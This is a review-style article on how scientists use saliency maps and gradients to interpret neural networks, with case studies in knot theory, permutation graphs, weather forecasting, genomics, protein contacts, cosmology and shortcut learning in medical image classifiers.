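The first conjecture was that there are constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ such that, for every hyperbolic knot $K$ with signature $\sigma(K)$ and volume $\text{vol}(K)$,

$$|2\sigma(K) - \text{slope}(K)| < c_1\,\text{vol}(K) + c_2$$

In other words, the gap between twice the signature and the slope grows no faster than the volume. Several large datasets were consistent with this. Davies and colleagues then tried to disprove it using about 36,000 knots that random sampling would hardly ever produce. They made each knot from four to six parallel strands by twisting neighbouring strands around each other at least three times in either direction, repeating the pattern up to ten times, and joining the ends. Among these knots, they found a way to construct counterexamples.

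No finite list of knots can refute the claim that suitable constants exist, because large enough constants would make the claim hold for every knot on the list. Refuting it requires an infinite family of knots in which the gap outgrows any fixed multiple of the volume. The computer search can only show where to look for such a family.

To repair the conjecture, the mathematicians went back to the saliency ranking. One of the next most salient inputs was the injectivity radius, roughly half the length of the shortest loop that can't be shrunk away, leaving aside the region next to the knot. With it they proved that there is a constant $c$ such that, for every hyperbolic knot,

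$$|2\sigma(K) - \text{slope}(K)| \le c\,\frac{\text{vol}(K)}{\text{inj}(K)^3}$$

When the injectivity radius is 0.5, the bound is $8c$ times the volume, but at 0.1 it rises to $1{,}000c$ times the volume and is too loose to be very informative. However, the radius is seldom very small, even for knots of large volume. The data show that $c$ must be at least 0.23392, and the researchers think it is reasonable to conjecture that 0.3 is enough. They also proved a version that replaces the injectivity radius with information about short loops.

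*Illuminating new and known relations between knot invariants* (Craven, Hughes and colleagues, 2022) states that a saliency map determined all four quantities in the theorem. This overstates the map's role, because the researchers had chosen the signature as the target before training, and the slope was not among the inputs that the map ranked.

The theorem holds even for hyperbolic knots unlike any in the data, and its proof does not depend on the network. The theorem does not show that the network computes the slope.

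### Permutations and their graphs

The second case concerns permutations, or reorderings, of $N$ objects. A swap of two objects is upward if it increases the number of pairs that are out of order. All the permutations that lie on sequences of upward swaps from one permutation to another, together with the swaps between them, form a graph called a Bruhat interval. The interval from 123 to 321 contains all six permutations of three objects.

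Each pair of permutations also has a Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial, which mathematicians use to study the basic building blocks of symmetry. The known methods for computing it use labels that identify the permutation at each node of the graph. In the 1980s, George Lusztig and Matthew Dyer independently proposed the combinatorial invariance conjecture, which states that the shape of the graph alone determines the polynomial. The conjecture is hard to investigate by eye because the graph for a pair of permutations of nine objects can have 362,880 nodes.

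Davies and colleagues trained a network that passes numbers along the edges of the unlabelled graph to predict the polynomial's coefficients. In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, a review of their study, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2021) reports that the network's accuracy ranged from 63% to 98%, depending on the coefficient. Accuracy rose to between 95.6% and 99% when the network received a subgraph that earlier mathematical work had suggested.

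The group then used saliency to pick out parts of each graph $G$. They kept the nodes $v$ whose features $x_v$ had a large effect on the loss:

$$S_G = \left\{v \in G : \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_v}\right| > C_k\right\}$$

The threshold $C_k$ was the 99th percentile of the values across the dataset. Finally, they restored the labels, which the network had never received, and counted the types of swap in these salient subgraphs.

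Swaps that involve the first or last object, called extremal reflections, were more common than in the graphs as a whole, and swaps of neighbouring objects were less common. The researchers compared ten retrainings with ten random samples from the dataset using a t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain. The p-value was about one in ten million for the extremal swaps and even smaller for the neighbouring ones. The excess of extremal swaps appeared in predictions of the higher coefficients, those of $q^3$ and $q^4$.

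This test compares the salient subgraphs with the data, not with maps from an untrained network, so on its own it can't show that the excess came from training. The excess was still a valuable clue because the mathematicians had not expected it. They could see from the definition of the polynomials why neighbouring swaps might differ from the rest, but not why extremal ones should matter.

While trying to explain the excess, they divided each interval into two parts. The extremal swaps generate one part, which is a hypercube (a cube generalized to any number of dimensions). The other part has the shape of an interval for $N - 1$ objects. They proved that every Bruhat interval has a standard division of this kind, and that a formula computes the Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial from it.

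The theorem doesn't prove combinatorial invariance, because finding the standard division requires the labels. The companion paper with the mathematical details, *Towards combinatorial invariance for Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials* (2021), calls the labels "forbidden information". *The BBDVW Conjecture for Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials of lower intervals* (2024) notes that two intervals of the same shape can have standard divisions of different shapes. Blundell, Buesing and colleagues therefore conjectured in 2021 that the formula works for any hypercube division, which can be identified without labels. They checked this by computer for about 3 million intervals of up to seven objects and more than 130,000 intervals of eight or nine.

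### The conjecture's present status

Mathematicians have since proved parts of the combinatorial invariance conjecture. Barkley and Gaetz (2023), in *Combinatorial invariance for Kazhdan-Lusztig R-polynomials of elementary intervals*, adapted the hypercube divisions to prove it for one class of intervals. Barkley, Gaetz and Lam (2026), in *Combinatorial invariance for the coefficient of q in Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials*, proved it for that single coefficient. *Double shortcuts of standard hypercube decompositions* (May 2026) still described the full conjecture as open and the hypercube approach as very promising.

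In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased AI model, one of which claims to prove the conjecture. Specialists have so far been cautious. *Flip Combinatorial Invariance for flipclasses with small residues* (Esposito, Marietti and Paolini, 2026) says only that the manuscript "claims to prove" it, and *A simple classification of the special matchings in the symmetric group* (Caselli and Marietti, 2026) leaves its "eventual status" open. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* (International Business Times) reports that OpenAI acknowledges that proofs in the collection that have not been formally checked may contain errors. Checking could take a while, since mathematicians at a meeting in London that month complained of almost impenetrable AI-written papers, as *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*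 (Hindustan Times) reports.

Even if the proof is correct, it may not settle the conjecture about the formula. If the formula works for every hypercube division, then combinatorial invariance follows, but combinatorial invariance does not imply that the formula works for every division.

### Whether the knots needed a neural network

Davis accepts the mathematics but thinks Davies and colleagues overstated the role of deep learning. He points out that deep learning's only result in the knot study was that three of about a dozen inputs largely predict the signature. People chose the inputs, invented the slope, suspected there were counterexamples and wrote the proof. He sees no need for a network with 200,000 adjustable numbers and thinks conventional statistics would probably have been enough, because the study had so few inputs, a fairly simple relation and almost three million examples.

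Whether he is right depends on which statistics one has in mind. Take four knots with $b = 1$:

| $\lambda$ | $a$ | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 4 |
| 8 | −1 | −4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | −1 | −2 |

The average slope is 0 for both values of $\lambda$, so the correlation between $\lambda$ and the slope is zero, even though doubling $\lambda$ doubles the slope. In data where positive and negative values of $a$ are equally common, a table of correlations could easily have missed two of the three quantities. More flexible methods would not have this problem, and Davis suggests one, the support vector machine. His claim is therefore plausible, but he didn't test it.

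Gukov, Halverson and Ruehle (2024), in *Rigor with Machine Learning from Field Theory to the Poincaré Conjecture*, note that string theorists had earlier generated conjectures with simpler methods, such as decision trees and logistic regression. People can read a relation directly from such models without an attribution method.

Sometimes an exhaustive search finds a more informative input than a saliency map does. Craven and colleagues trained networks to predict an invariant called $\varepsilon$ from the Jones polynomial, an algebraic invariant of knots. They evaluated the polynomial at five random points, and layer-wise relevance propagation singled out one of them, which suggested that one point might be enough. A network that received only the value at that point was right 82.0% of the time. They then trained a separate network on each point in a grid and found one that gave 96.1% accuracy,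 almost as good as the 96.2% from the full polynomial.

Davis is more favourable about the permutations. His argument about ordinary statistics doesn't apply because the inputs are enormous graphs with a complicated relation to the output. The network also pointed to edges that the mathematicians had not anticipated. He still notes that they needed expert knowledge at nearly every stage, including the design of the network. He would also like to know how many ways of presenting the graphs they tried before one worked, which would show how much effort the network saved.

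Davis's last objection is to the phrase "guiding human intuition". He thinks intuition is a sense of why something is true, and a report that certain features predict an answer 78% of the time doesn't provide that. The dispute is partly about words, since Davis agrees that the networks gave useful advice about which features to study.

### Shortcuts in knot classifiers

High accuracy is weaker evidence when the inputs are not invariants. Several groups have trained networks to identify knots with over 99% accuracy from the three-dimensional coordinates of points along them, or from related measurements. *Shortcut learning in geometric knot classification* (Mihajlovic and Michieletto, 2026) shows that such networks can succeed without learning anything about knottedness, much as medical classifiers can rely on features unrelated to disease.

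The training knots came from simulations of a flexible chain of beads, which produce a narrow range of shapes. In these data, the simplest knot, the trefoil, is coiled differently from an unknotted loop. Writhe measures this coiling, and deforming a loop can change its writhe without changing the knot. The researchers found that the mutual information between writhe and knot type was 0.69, close to the maximum of 0.693 for two equally common types, so writhe alone was practically enough to identify the knot.

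They then generated loops with a much wider range of shapes, for which the mutual information was only 0.03. On these loops, networks trained on the simulated chains were right about 50% of the time when given coordinates, which is no better than guessing, and about 70% of the time when given a table of local writhe values. This alone doesn't prove that the networks had used a shortcut, because the new task is harder. Even networks trained on the new loops were right only 49.9% of the time with coordinates and 67.2% with writhe.

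Saliency gave a more specific clue by showing that total writhe had by far the largest effect in a network trained on a handful of geometric measurements from the simulated chains. That network was not one of the coordinate classifiers, so the researchers also tested those directly. They took unknotted loops that the classifiers had labelled as trefoils and gradually smoothed them without changing the knot type. The predictions switched to "unknotted" when the writhe fell below about 3, whereas a classifier that had learned to recognise knots would have given the same answer throughout.

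This shortcut could not affect the signature study, because deforming a knot changes neither the inputs nor the target. The study was still vulnerable to unrepresentative data, as the failed conjecture showed.

### From prediction to proof

The two successful cases suggest a procedure that others can follow:

1. Predict one quantity from others, and compare the accuracy on held-out examples with a simple baseline. If the prediction fails, there may still be a pattern that is too complicated for the network.
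2. Attribute the predictions to the inputs. Put the inputs on a common scale first, and repeat the calculation over several retrainings.
3. Retrain on the highest-ranked inputs alone. If accuracy holds up, they are sufficient. Training another network on the remaining inputs would show whether those contain the same information.
4. Simplify. Look for a single meaningful quantity or structure, and test it with a model simple enough to write down.
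5. Seek counterexamples among specially constructed cases. More random examples will mostly resemble those that suggested the conjecture.
6. Prove the result. If a counterexample turns up first, the inputs next in the ranking are a reasonable place to look for what is missing.

Researchers usually repeat the steps rather than go through them once, and people do most of the work in the last three. The procedure also needs many examples, and the pattern must be visible in those small enough to compute.

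Small examples can mislead even when there are many of them. Craven and colleagues point out that all but 32 of the 1,701,936 knots with up to 16 crossings are hyperbolic. From these numbers, one would expect the proportion of hyperbolic knots to approach 100% as knots get more complicated, but that would contradict another conjecture that mathematicians find more believable.

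## Maps in weather, genomics and cosmology

In some fields, natural scientists can compare a saliency map with knowledge from outside the network, such as the equations of physics or the results of laboratory experiments. They cannot settle whether a pattern in the map is real by proving a theorem, as a mathematician can.

| Field | Input | Map | What researchers compared it with |
|---|---|---|---|
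| Weather | The state of the atmosphere at one moment | Gradient of a forecast | The same gradient from a physics-based model |
| Genomics | A DNA sequence | Corrected gradient, or the effect of changing each letter | Planted patterns and laboratory measurements |
| Proteins | An amino-acid sequence | The effect of each change on every other position | Measured protein structures |
| Cosmology | A simulated map of matter | Gradient | Standard statistics of the same maps |

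### Recovering known climate patterns

Toms, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2019) showed in *Physically Interpretable Neural Networks for the Geosciences* that maps could recover known patterns of climate variability. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which explains one case at a time, and a technique they call optimal input. The second technique repeatedly adjusts an input to raise a chosen output, which gives a single typical pattern for that output.

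They also proposed that what a network has learned could be the main scientific result, and the prediction only a means to it. Recovering known patterns is a necessary first step, but it doesn't show that an unfamiliar pattern would be correct. Later work on baselines and on artificial climate data with known answers showed that this takes a lot of care.

### The sensitivities of storm Xynthia

Storm Xynthia formed south of the Azores on 26 February 2010, reached western France two days later and killed more than 50 people in Europe. In *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025) used an AI weather model to calculate which features of the atmosphere on 26 February determined the strength of the winds over the Bay of Biscay 36 hours later. They compared the result with one that two of them had obtained from a physics-based model and published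 with other colleagues in 2014.

The AI model, called SFNO, takes 73 quantities at each point of a global grid with a spacing of a quarter of a degree, or about 76 million input features. It predicts the same quantities six hours later, so a 36-hour forecast applies it six times. The researchers then reduced the forecast to one number, the average kinetic energy of the wind over $N$ grid points in the Bay of Biscay:

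$$KE = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_i \left(u_i^2 + v_i^2\right)$$

Here $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the eastward and northward wind speeds at point $i$. Backpropagation through all six steps takes minutes on an ordinary processor and gives the gradient of this number with respect to every feature of the starting state.

Meteorologists could compute such gradients before AI weather models existed. They use an adjoint model, which works backwards through a linearized version of the physical equations. Higgs (2026) explains in a post for the University of Reading that this calculation is closely related to computing the gradient of an AI model. The plain gradient is therefore the right map to compare with the adjoint model's results, because an attribution method would have measured something different.

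The two sets of maps showed the same main causes. Xynthia formed at the edge of an atmospheric river, a band of moist air about 6,500 km long and 700 km wide. In both models, the winds were most sensitive to moisture in a narrow filament within this band, and adding moisture there strengthened them. Drier air on either side of the filament also strengthened them, so the winds depended on the contrast in moisture. The temperature maps followed the same filament, and the maps for the north–south wind had the same S-shaped pattern off Portugal. The AI model's patterns were coarser, and their peaks were generally lower.

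For some quantities, Baño-Medina and colleagues could check only whether the AI model's maps made physical sense. When they raised the forecast length from 24 to 48 hours, the sensitive areas moved west, as expected at a latitude where weather generally travels east. But the forecast winds also responded to humidity high in the atmosphere. The researchers know of no physical reason for this and suspect that the model learned a spurious correlation.

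The AI model was also far more sensitive to geopotential, a measure of the height at which the air has a given pressure, than to any other variable. The physics-based model derives geopotential from its other variables, so it has no geopotential map to compare. Geopotential is closely tied to temperature and pressure, and a network that receives all three can rely on one and make little use of the others.

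### Testing the storm maps

Baño-Medina and colleagues also changed the starting state in the direction of the gradient. They kept the changes within the usual measurement errors, at most about 1 m/s for wind and 1 K for temperature. The changes raised the forecast kinetic energy by up to 70 m²/s² in parts of a region where the original forecast exceeded 200 m²/s². Changes in the opposite direction lowered it by about as much. The original changes applied 20 degrees farther west hardly affected the forecast.

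These tests show that the gradient describes the AI model correctly. They are weaker evidence that the model's physics is right, because following any model's gradient should raise that model's output. The response of other quantities is a better test of the physics. The changes in wind resembled those in the physics-based model, but surface pressure changed less. The researchers take this as a sign that the AI model does not link its variables quite consistently.

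They conclude that AI weather models can learn physical relationships "to some degree", which is a fair summary of results from one storm. They compared the maps only by eye, because the two models start from different data, use different grids and do not have all the same variables. They also had no control maps like those in the tornado study. Both models received the same atmospheric river, so part of the resemblance may come from the input, and a map from an untrained network would show how much.

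Xynthia was in the AI model's training data, which the researchers consider harmless because the storm made up only 0.01% of the samples and training did not target 36-hour forecasts. The bigger question is whether the relationships hold for weather unlike anything in the data. Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out of distribution gray swan tropical cyclones*, removed all Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones from a model's training data and tested it on Category 5 storms. The model could not forecast them accurately, although it showed some ability to apply what it had learned from strong storms in one region to another. A network can therefore have reasonable sensitivities for familiar storms without learning laws that extend to stronger ones.

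Forecasts can also look right while breaking physical rules. Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts* describes a study of two AI models that simulated storms that looked convincing but departed from the expected balance between wind and pressure, particularly near the centre. A sensitivity map for the average wind over a large area might not reveal this error.

Baño-Medina and colleagues hope to use the method for forecasts of more than five days, where adjoint models become unreliable because they assume that small changes grow linearly. They argue that backpropagation does not make this assumption. The network's forecast does not assume linear growth, but a gradient from any model is exact only for very small changes. Over 36 hours, the positive and negative changes had nearly opposite effects, so the gradient was a good approximation. Longer forecasts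 would need the same check.

CW3E, the centre in San Diego where several of the researchers work, wants to use the maps to decide where aircraft should take measurements before a storm (CW3E, 2025). A partly wrong map could still be useful, because forecasters can check whether the extra measurements improve forecasts.

### DNA as numbers

A DNA sequence consists of the letters A, C, G and T. A network usually receives each letter as four numbers, with a 1 for the letter present and 0 for the other three. In this one-hot encoding, A is (1, 0, 0, 0) and C is (0, 1, 0, 0). A sequence of 200 letters becomes 800 input features.

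The most direct map comes from in silico mutagenesis, which changes one letter of a DNA sequence at a time and records how the model's prediction changes. Each position has three possible replacements, so a sequence of 200 letters requires predictions for 600 altered copies and the original. Every copy is a possible DNA sequence, so the method avoids the unrealistic inputs created by covering parts of photographs with grey squares.

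A map made by altering one feature at a time can miss features that work together or duplicate one another. *Visualizing complex feature interactions and feature sharing in genomic deep neural networks* (2019) points out that testing combinations quickly becomes impractical. There are 179,100 ways to change two letters in a 200-letter DNA sequence.

### The meaningless part of a DNA gradient

The gradient is much faster, because one backward pass covers every letter. But it includes a component that has nothing to do with DNA, as Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023) explain in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*. The four numbers at each position always add up to 1, but the gradient also includes the effect of raising all four together, which never happens in real data. Training does not determine how the network behaves on such inputs, so this part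 of the gradient is largely arbitrary.

The correction subtracts the average of the four gradient values at each position:

$$G_a^{\text{corrected}} = G_a - \frac{1}{4}\left(G_A + G_C + G_G + G_T\right)$$

Suppose the letter at some position is A, and the average of the four gradient values is 0.6:

| | A | C | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
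| Corrected gradient | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.3 | 0.1 |

Replacing A with C lowers the first input feature by 1 and raises the second by 1. The estimated effect is 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4 with the original gradient and −0.1 − 0.3 = −0.4 with the corrected one. The correction therefore does not change the estimated effect of any mutation.

Adding $10(x_A + x_C + x_G + x_T - 1)$ to the network's output changes no prediction, because the expression in brackets is always zero for real DNA. But the gradient becomes (10.9, 10.5, 10.3, 10.7), so a map of the letters present would show 10.9 at this A instead of 0.9. Subtracting the new average of 10.6 gives the same corrected values as before. The gradients of class scores have a similar ambiguity, but here a single subtraction removes it.

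The corrected value of the letter present is three quarters of the difference between that letter's gradient and the average gradient of the other three. For the A in the table, this is 0.75 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.3. The corrected value estimates, up to a constant factor, how much the prediction would fall on average if another letter replaced the one present.

Majdandzic and colleagues tested the correction on 20,000 artificial sequences in which they had planted known motifs, short DNA patterns that proteins bind to. They trained four network designs 50 times each. The correction consistently made the maps match the planted motifs better, whether the maps came from plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients or expected gradients.

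They also measured the angle between each gradient and the directions in which real data can vary. An angle of 0° means that the gradient has no arbitrary part, and 90° means that it is entirely arbitrary. The angle in the example above is about 70°. In their networks, 5% to 15% of positions had an angle above 60°. Larger random initial weights made the problem worse, which fits the explanation that training does not change the arbitrary part of the gradient.

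For networks trained on real DNA, nobody knows the correct map, so the evidence for the correction is mostly visual. The corrected maps tended to show known motifs more cleanly and rarely looked worse. Majdandzic and colleagues recommend always applying the correction, which takes one line of code, but warn that it removes only one source of noise. In silico mutagenesis doesn't need it, because each altered sequence is still a valid DNA sequence.

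### Testing AlphaGenome against experiments

AlphaGenome, a model from Google DeepMind, reads a million letters of DNA and predicts 5,930 sets of measurements for human cells, such as how active each gene is in a given tissue. In *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*, Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues (2026) interpret the model mainly by in silico mutagenesis. The model takes just under a second to process each altered sequence on a fast processor. Testing all three possible substitutions for every letter of the input would take about five weeks, so they map short stretches around points of interest.

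With so many outputs, the user must also choose which number to explain. *Massively parallel characterization and predictive modelling of neuronal regulatory variation* (2026) describes the recommended choices. For example, the effect on DNA accessibility comes from a window of 501 DNA letters around the change, and the effect on gene activity comes from the parts of the gene that end up in its RNA.

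One of the maps covers a mutation, found in a type of leukaemia, that inserts extra letters about 7,500 letters away from the gene *TAL1* and makes the gene more active. In the normal sequence, no single change within 40 letters of that point affected the predicted activity of *TAL1*. In the mutated sequence, the map highlighted a binding site for the protein MYB, which laboratory work had already identified as the cause. It also highlighted a second possible binding site nearby. The role of this second site is unknown and needs laboratory testing, like the nitrosamine result in the chemistry experiment.

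A single example could be lucky, so broader tests are stronger evidence. The most direct test of in silico mutagenesis is to make the same changes to real DNA. For one dataset, researchers changed short regulatory sequences one letter at a time and measured the activity of each version. AlphaGenome's predictions of DNA accessibility in the matching cell type had a correlation of 0.57 with these measurements, about the same as the best earlier models. Combining many of its outputs in a fitted regression raised the correlation to 0.65.

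In another experiment, researchers silenced distant stretches of DNA in living cells to find out which genes they control. AlphaGenome predicted these links almost as well as a specialized model trained for the task, without such training itself. Adding a score based on AlphaGenome's input gradients to the specialized model gave the best results at every distance. AlphaGenome still underestimated the influence of very distant stretches, so low saliency far from a gene is only weak evidence that the DNA there has no effect on it.

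Avsec and colleagues also compared predictions with natural variants that statistical studies had singled out as likely causes of differences between people. These correlations show an important limit:

| Effect of the variant on | Correlation with signs | Correlation of sizes only |
|---|---|---|
| How accessible the DNA is | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Binding of the protein SPI1 | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Gene activity | 0.39 | 0.20 |

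A model can achieve a high correlation just by getting the directions of the effects right. For example, if four true effects are 2, 1, −1 and −2 and the model predicts 1, 2, −2 and −1, the correlation is 0.8, although the model ranks the sizes in exactly the wrong order. AlphaGenome does better than this, but its maps are a better guide to whether a letter raises or lowers gene activity than to how much it matters. People usually look for the brightest letters in a map, so they rely on the sizes of the effects more than the directions.

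AlphaGenome matched or beat the best available models in 25 of 26 tests of variant effects, according to its developers. They have not tested how well it predicts differences between whole personal genomes, a known weakness of such models.

### Reading contacts from a protein language model

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes. When two distant parts of a chain touch in the folded protein, related species that differ in one part often have a compensating difference in the other. The language model ESM-2 was trained only on protein sequences, by filling in hidden amino acids, so it may have learned these dependencies.

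A single value per position cannot show which positions depend on each other. Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, therefore computed a larger table, the categorical Jacobian:

1. Replace the amino acid at one position with each of the 20 kinds in turn.
2. Each time, record how much the model's scores for all 20 kinds change at every position.
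3. Do this for every position in the chain.
4. For each pair of positions, combine the 400 recorded changes into one number by squaring them, adding them up and taking the square root.
5. Subtract the amount expected from how strongly each position interacts with everything else.

If there were only two kinds of amino acid, a pair of positions might have the changes 0.3, −0.3, −0.4 and 0.4. These sum to 0, but step 4 gives 0.71, so changes with opposite signs don't cancel out and the link is still detected. A protein of 256 amino acids needs 5,120 altered sequences, and the full table has about 26 million entries.

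Zhang and colleagues tested the result on 1,431 proteins with known structures. For a protein of length $L$, they took the $L/2$ strongest links between positions more than 24 apart and counted how many were real contacts, meaning that the two amino acids lie within a nanometre of each other:

| Method | Share of predicted contacts that were real |
|---|---|
| Linear statistical model of related proteins | 0.67 |
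| Categorical Jacobian of ESM-2 | 0.80 |
| Predictor trained on known contacts | 0.87 |

The Jacobian used no protein structures, so its contacts show what the language model had learned from sequences. An ordinary gradient works less well. Tiny changes to the one-hot input hardly affected the model's output, and accuracy improved with larger steps and was highest when the whole amino acid was swapped.

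Predicting contacts correctly does not show that the model has learned the physics of folding. Zhang and colleagues looked at 18 shortened versions of proteins, each missing a piece of the folded structure. For myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle, the shortened version lacks two of the spiral segments called helices. A structure predictor built on ESM-2 left the rest almost unchanged, exposing a water-repelling patch where the helices had been. That shape is unlikely, although nobody has measured the real one. AlphaFold2, which compares related sequences instead of using a language model, made the same mistake.

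The researchers then hid most of each protein and revealed it gradually. Revealing the amino acids next to two touching segments restored the predicted contact about three times as effectively as revealing the same number elsewhere. In one protein, the predicted contact was absent with 13 neighbours revealed on each side and fully present with 14. The researchers infer that the model has memorized which local patterns tend to pair up, though they cannot rule out that it has also learned whole folds. Its predicted contacts can therefore be correct even though it finds them by a kind of lookup.

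The method may not transfer to other molecules. *Detecting and quantifying overparametrization in RNA language models with REDIAL* (2026) finds it noisy for RNA models and proposes an alternative.

### What a network sees in maps of matter

The gravity of matter between us and distant galaxies slightly distorts the galaxies' images, an effect called weak lensing. Astronomers use these distortions to map how much matter lies in each direction. In *Interpreting deep learning models for weak lensing*, Zorrilla Matilla, Sharma and colleagues (2020) studied a network that estimates two properties of the universe from a 512 by 512 pixel map: how much matter the universe contains and how strongly that matter clumps together. The maps came from simulations of 101 universes with different values of these properties. Pixels are positive where there is more matter than average and negative where there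 is less.

Before looking at any saliency map, the researchers checked whether the network had found information that the usual statistics miss. Cosmologists usually summarize lensing maps with a few statistics, including the strength of the variations at each scale, the number of peaks and the shapes of the dense regions. Adding the network's estimates to all these statistics narrowed the range of plausible values by about 20%. The network's output also correlated only weakly with each statistic, so it had not just relearned them.

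They then tried seven saliency methods, which gave very different maps. To choose between them, they randomized the network's weights and measured the correlation between the maps before and after:

| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Gradient | −0.002 |
| Input times gradient | −0.003 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, epsilon rule | −0.011 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.152 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, alpha-beta rule | 0.463 |
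| Deconvnet | −0.731 |
| Deep Taylor decomposition | 0.882 |

Several methods that failed had highlighted the dense regions, so their maps would have looked convincing to a cosmologist. Zorrilla Matilla and colleagues kept only the first two methods. They rejected the epsilon rule because its correlation differed significantly from zero, but with 262,144 pixels even a negligible correlation is statistically significant. In this network the rule gives almost the same map as input times gradient, so rejecting it made little practical difference.

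For the two remaining methods, they squared the saliency values and added them up by region:

| Simulated maps | Region | Gradient | Input times gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | Less matter than average | 86% | 83% |
| With noise | Less matter than average | 13% | 2% |
| With noise | More than three standard deviations above average | 36% | 68% |

The study's abstract gives 69% instead of 83%. With either figure, the network was most sensitive to the emptier regions when the maps had no noise. Real measurements contain noise because galaxies are not perfectly round. This noise hides the faint signal from the emptier regions, so the network depends more on the densest ones.

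The gradient column is safer to rely on. Multiplying the gradient by the input favours extreme pixels whatever the network has learned, and squaring removes the signs that had helped this method pass the randomization test. If pixel values were normally distributed, those more than three standard deviations above average would make up 0.13% of the map but 1.5% of the total squared value, so a random gradient multiplied by the input would give them about eleven times their share of the map. The gradient alone still gives them 36%, far more than such rare pixels would get by chance.

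The standard statistics support the change, since with noise the network's output correlated more strongly with the number of high peaks and other measures of dense regions. In earlier simulations with somewhat lower noise, large empty regions contained most of the cosmological information. This matters for future surveys because the uncertain physics of gas and stars affects empty regions less than dense ones.

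All the background galaxies in these simulations were at the same distance, and the noise was simpler than in a real survey. The study also did not directly test how much the regions matter to the network's estimates. One way would be to blank out the densest pixels, retrain the network and measure how much less precise its estimates become, then do the same with an equal number of ordinary pixels.

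## From what the model uses to what is true of nature

A network may rely on features that predict the answer but play no part in the phenomenon. A faithful map will highlight those features without marking them as irrelevant.

### COVID-19 and the letters on an X-ray

In 2020, many groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained similar networks to find out what they learned. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021.

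Their first dataset followed common practice. The X-rays without COVID came from a collection of 112,120 images from one American hospital, and the 408 with COVID came from figures in scientific papers and from websites, so any consistent difference between the two sources matched the diagnosis perfectly. The networks did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost about half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did much worse on the first dataset, even though the Spanish images with and without COVID came from the same region.

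Such a drop can have other causes. For example, published X-rays may show unusually clear signs of disease. The researchers therefore counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID in it, but the drop remained. It also remained when they used simpler networks.

They then made saliency maps with expected gradients, using COVID-negative training images as the baselines. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, which differed in style between the two sources. Other highlighted areas included the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, where radiologists do not routinely look for COVID.

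To see what else distinguished the two groups of images, DeGrave and colleagues trained generative adversarial networks to redraw X-rays without COVID to resemble X-rays with it, and the reverse. The networks changed the shading in the lungs, as real disease would, but often also changed letters and borders. The classifiers reliably assigned the redrawn images to the new class. Because many features changed at once, this result doesn't show how much any one of them mattered.

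Swapping only the letters does show that. In one pair of X-rays, giving the negative image the positive image's letters multiplied the predicted odds of COVID by about a million. The reverse swap divided the positive image's odds by about 280. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size in each image. Four of these raised the negative image's odds more than the letters did, and none lowered the positive image's odds as much. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tend to be in positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700.

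Testing at a new hospital can't expose every shortcut. The patients' position differed between positive and negative images in both datasets, so some of the performance that remained in the Spanish test may also have come from a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from signs of disease. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the remaining half depended on position.

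The maps highlighted lungs and letters in the same way. Oh and Jin (2026) point out in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that it took knowledge of where the images came from and what radiologists examine to tell the two apart. None of this knowledge came from the networks.

Some shortcuts reflect a real association. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs show one. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that classifiers for this condition did worse on test data without X-rays that showed both the condition and a drain. A map that highlights the drain marks something associated with the disease, but a drain can't help diagnose an untreated patient.

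### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Letters on an X-ray are easy to recognise as irrelevant once a map highlights them. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines whether maps can reveal a shortcut when the user does not know what to look for.

The researchers planted a shortcut (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) in the training images of one class. The images were hand X-rays for estimating bone age, knee X-rays, and photographs of dogs. To check that a network had learned the shortcut, they added it to images that the network had placed in other classes. If more than 85% of these images moved to the shortcut's class, they counted the network as relying on the shortcut. If fewer than 10% moved for every combination of shortcut and class, they counted the network as normal.

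The researchers compared maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM). By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. These are the results for bone age with the hospital tag:

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network relies on the tag, tag in the image: its map against a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
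| Network ignores the tag, tag in the image: its map against a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| No tag in the image: the maps of the two networks against each other | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

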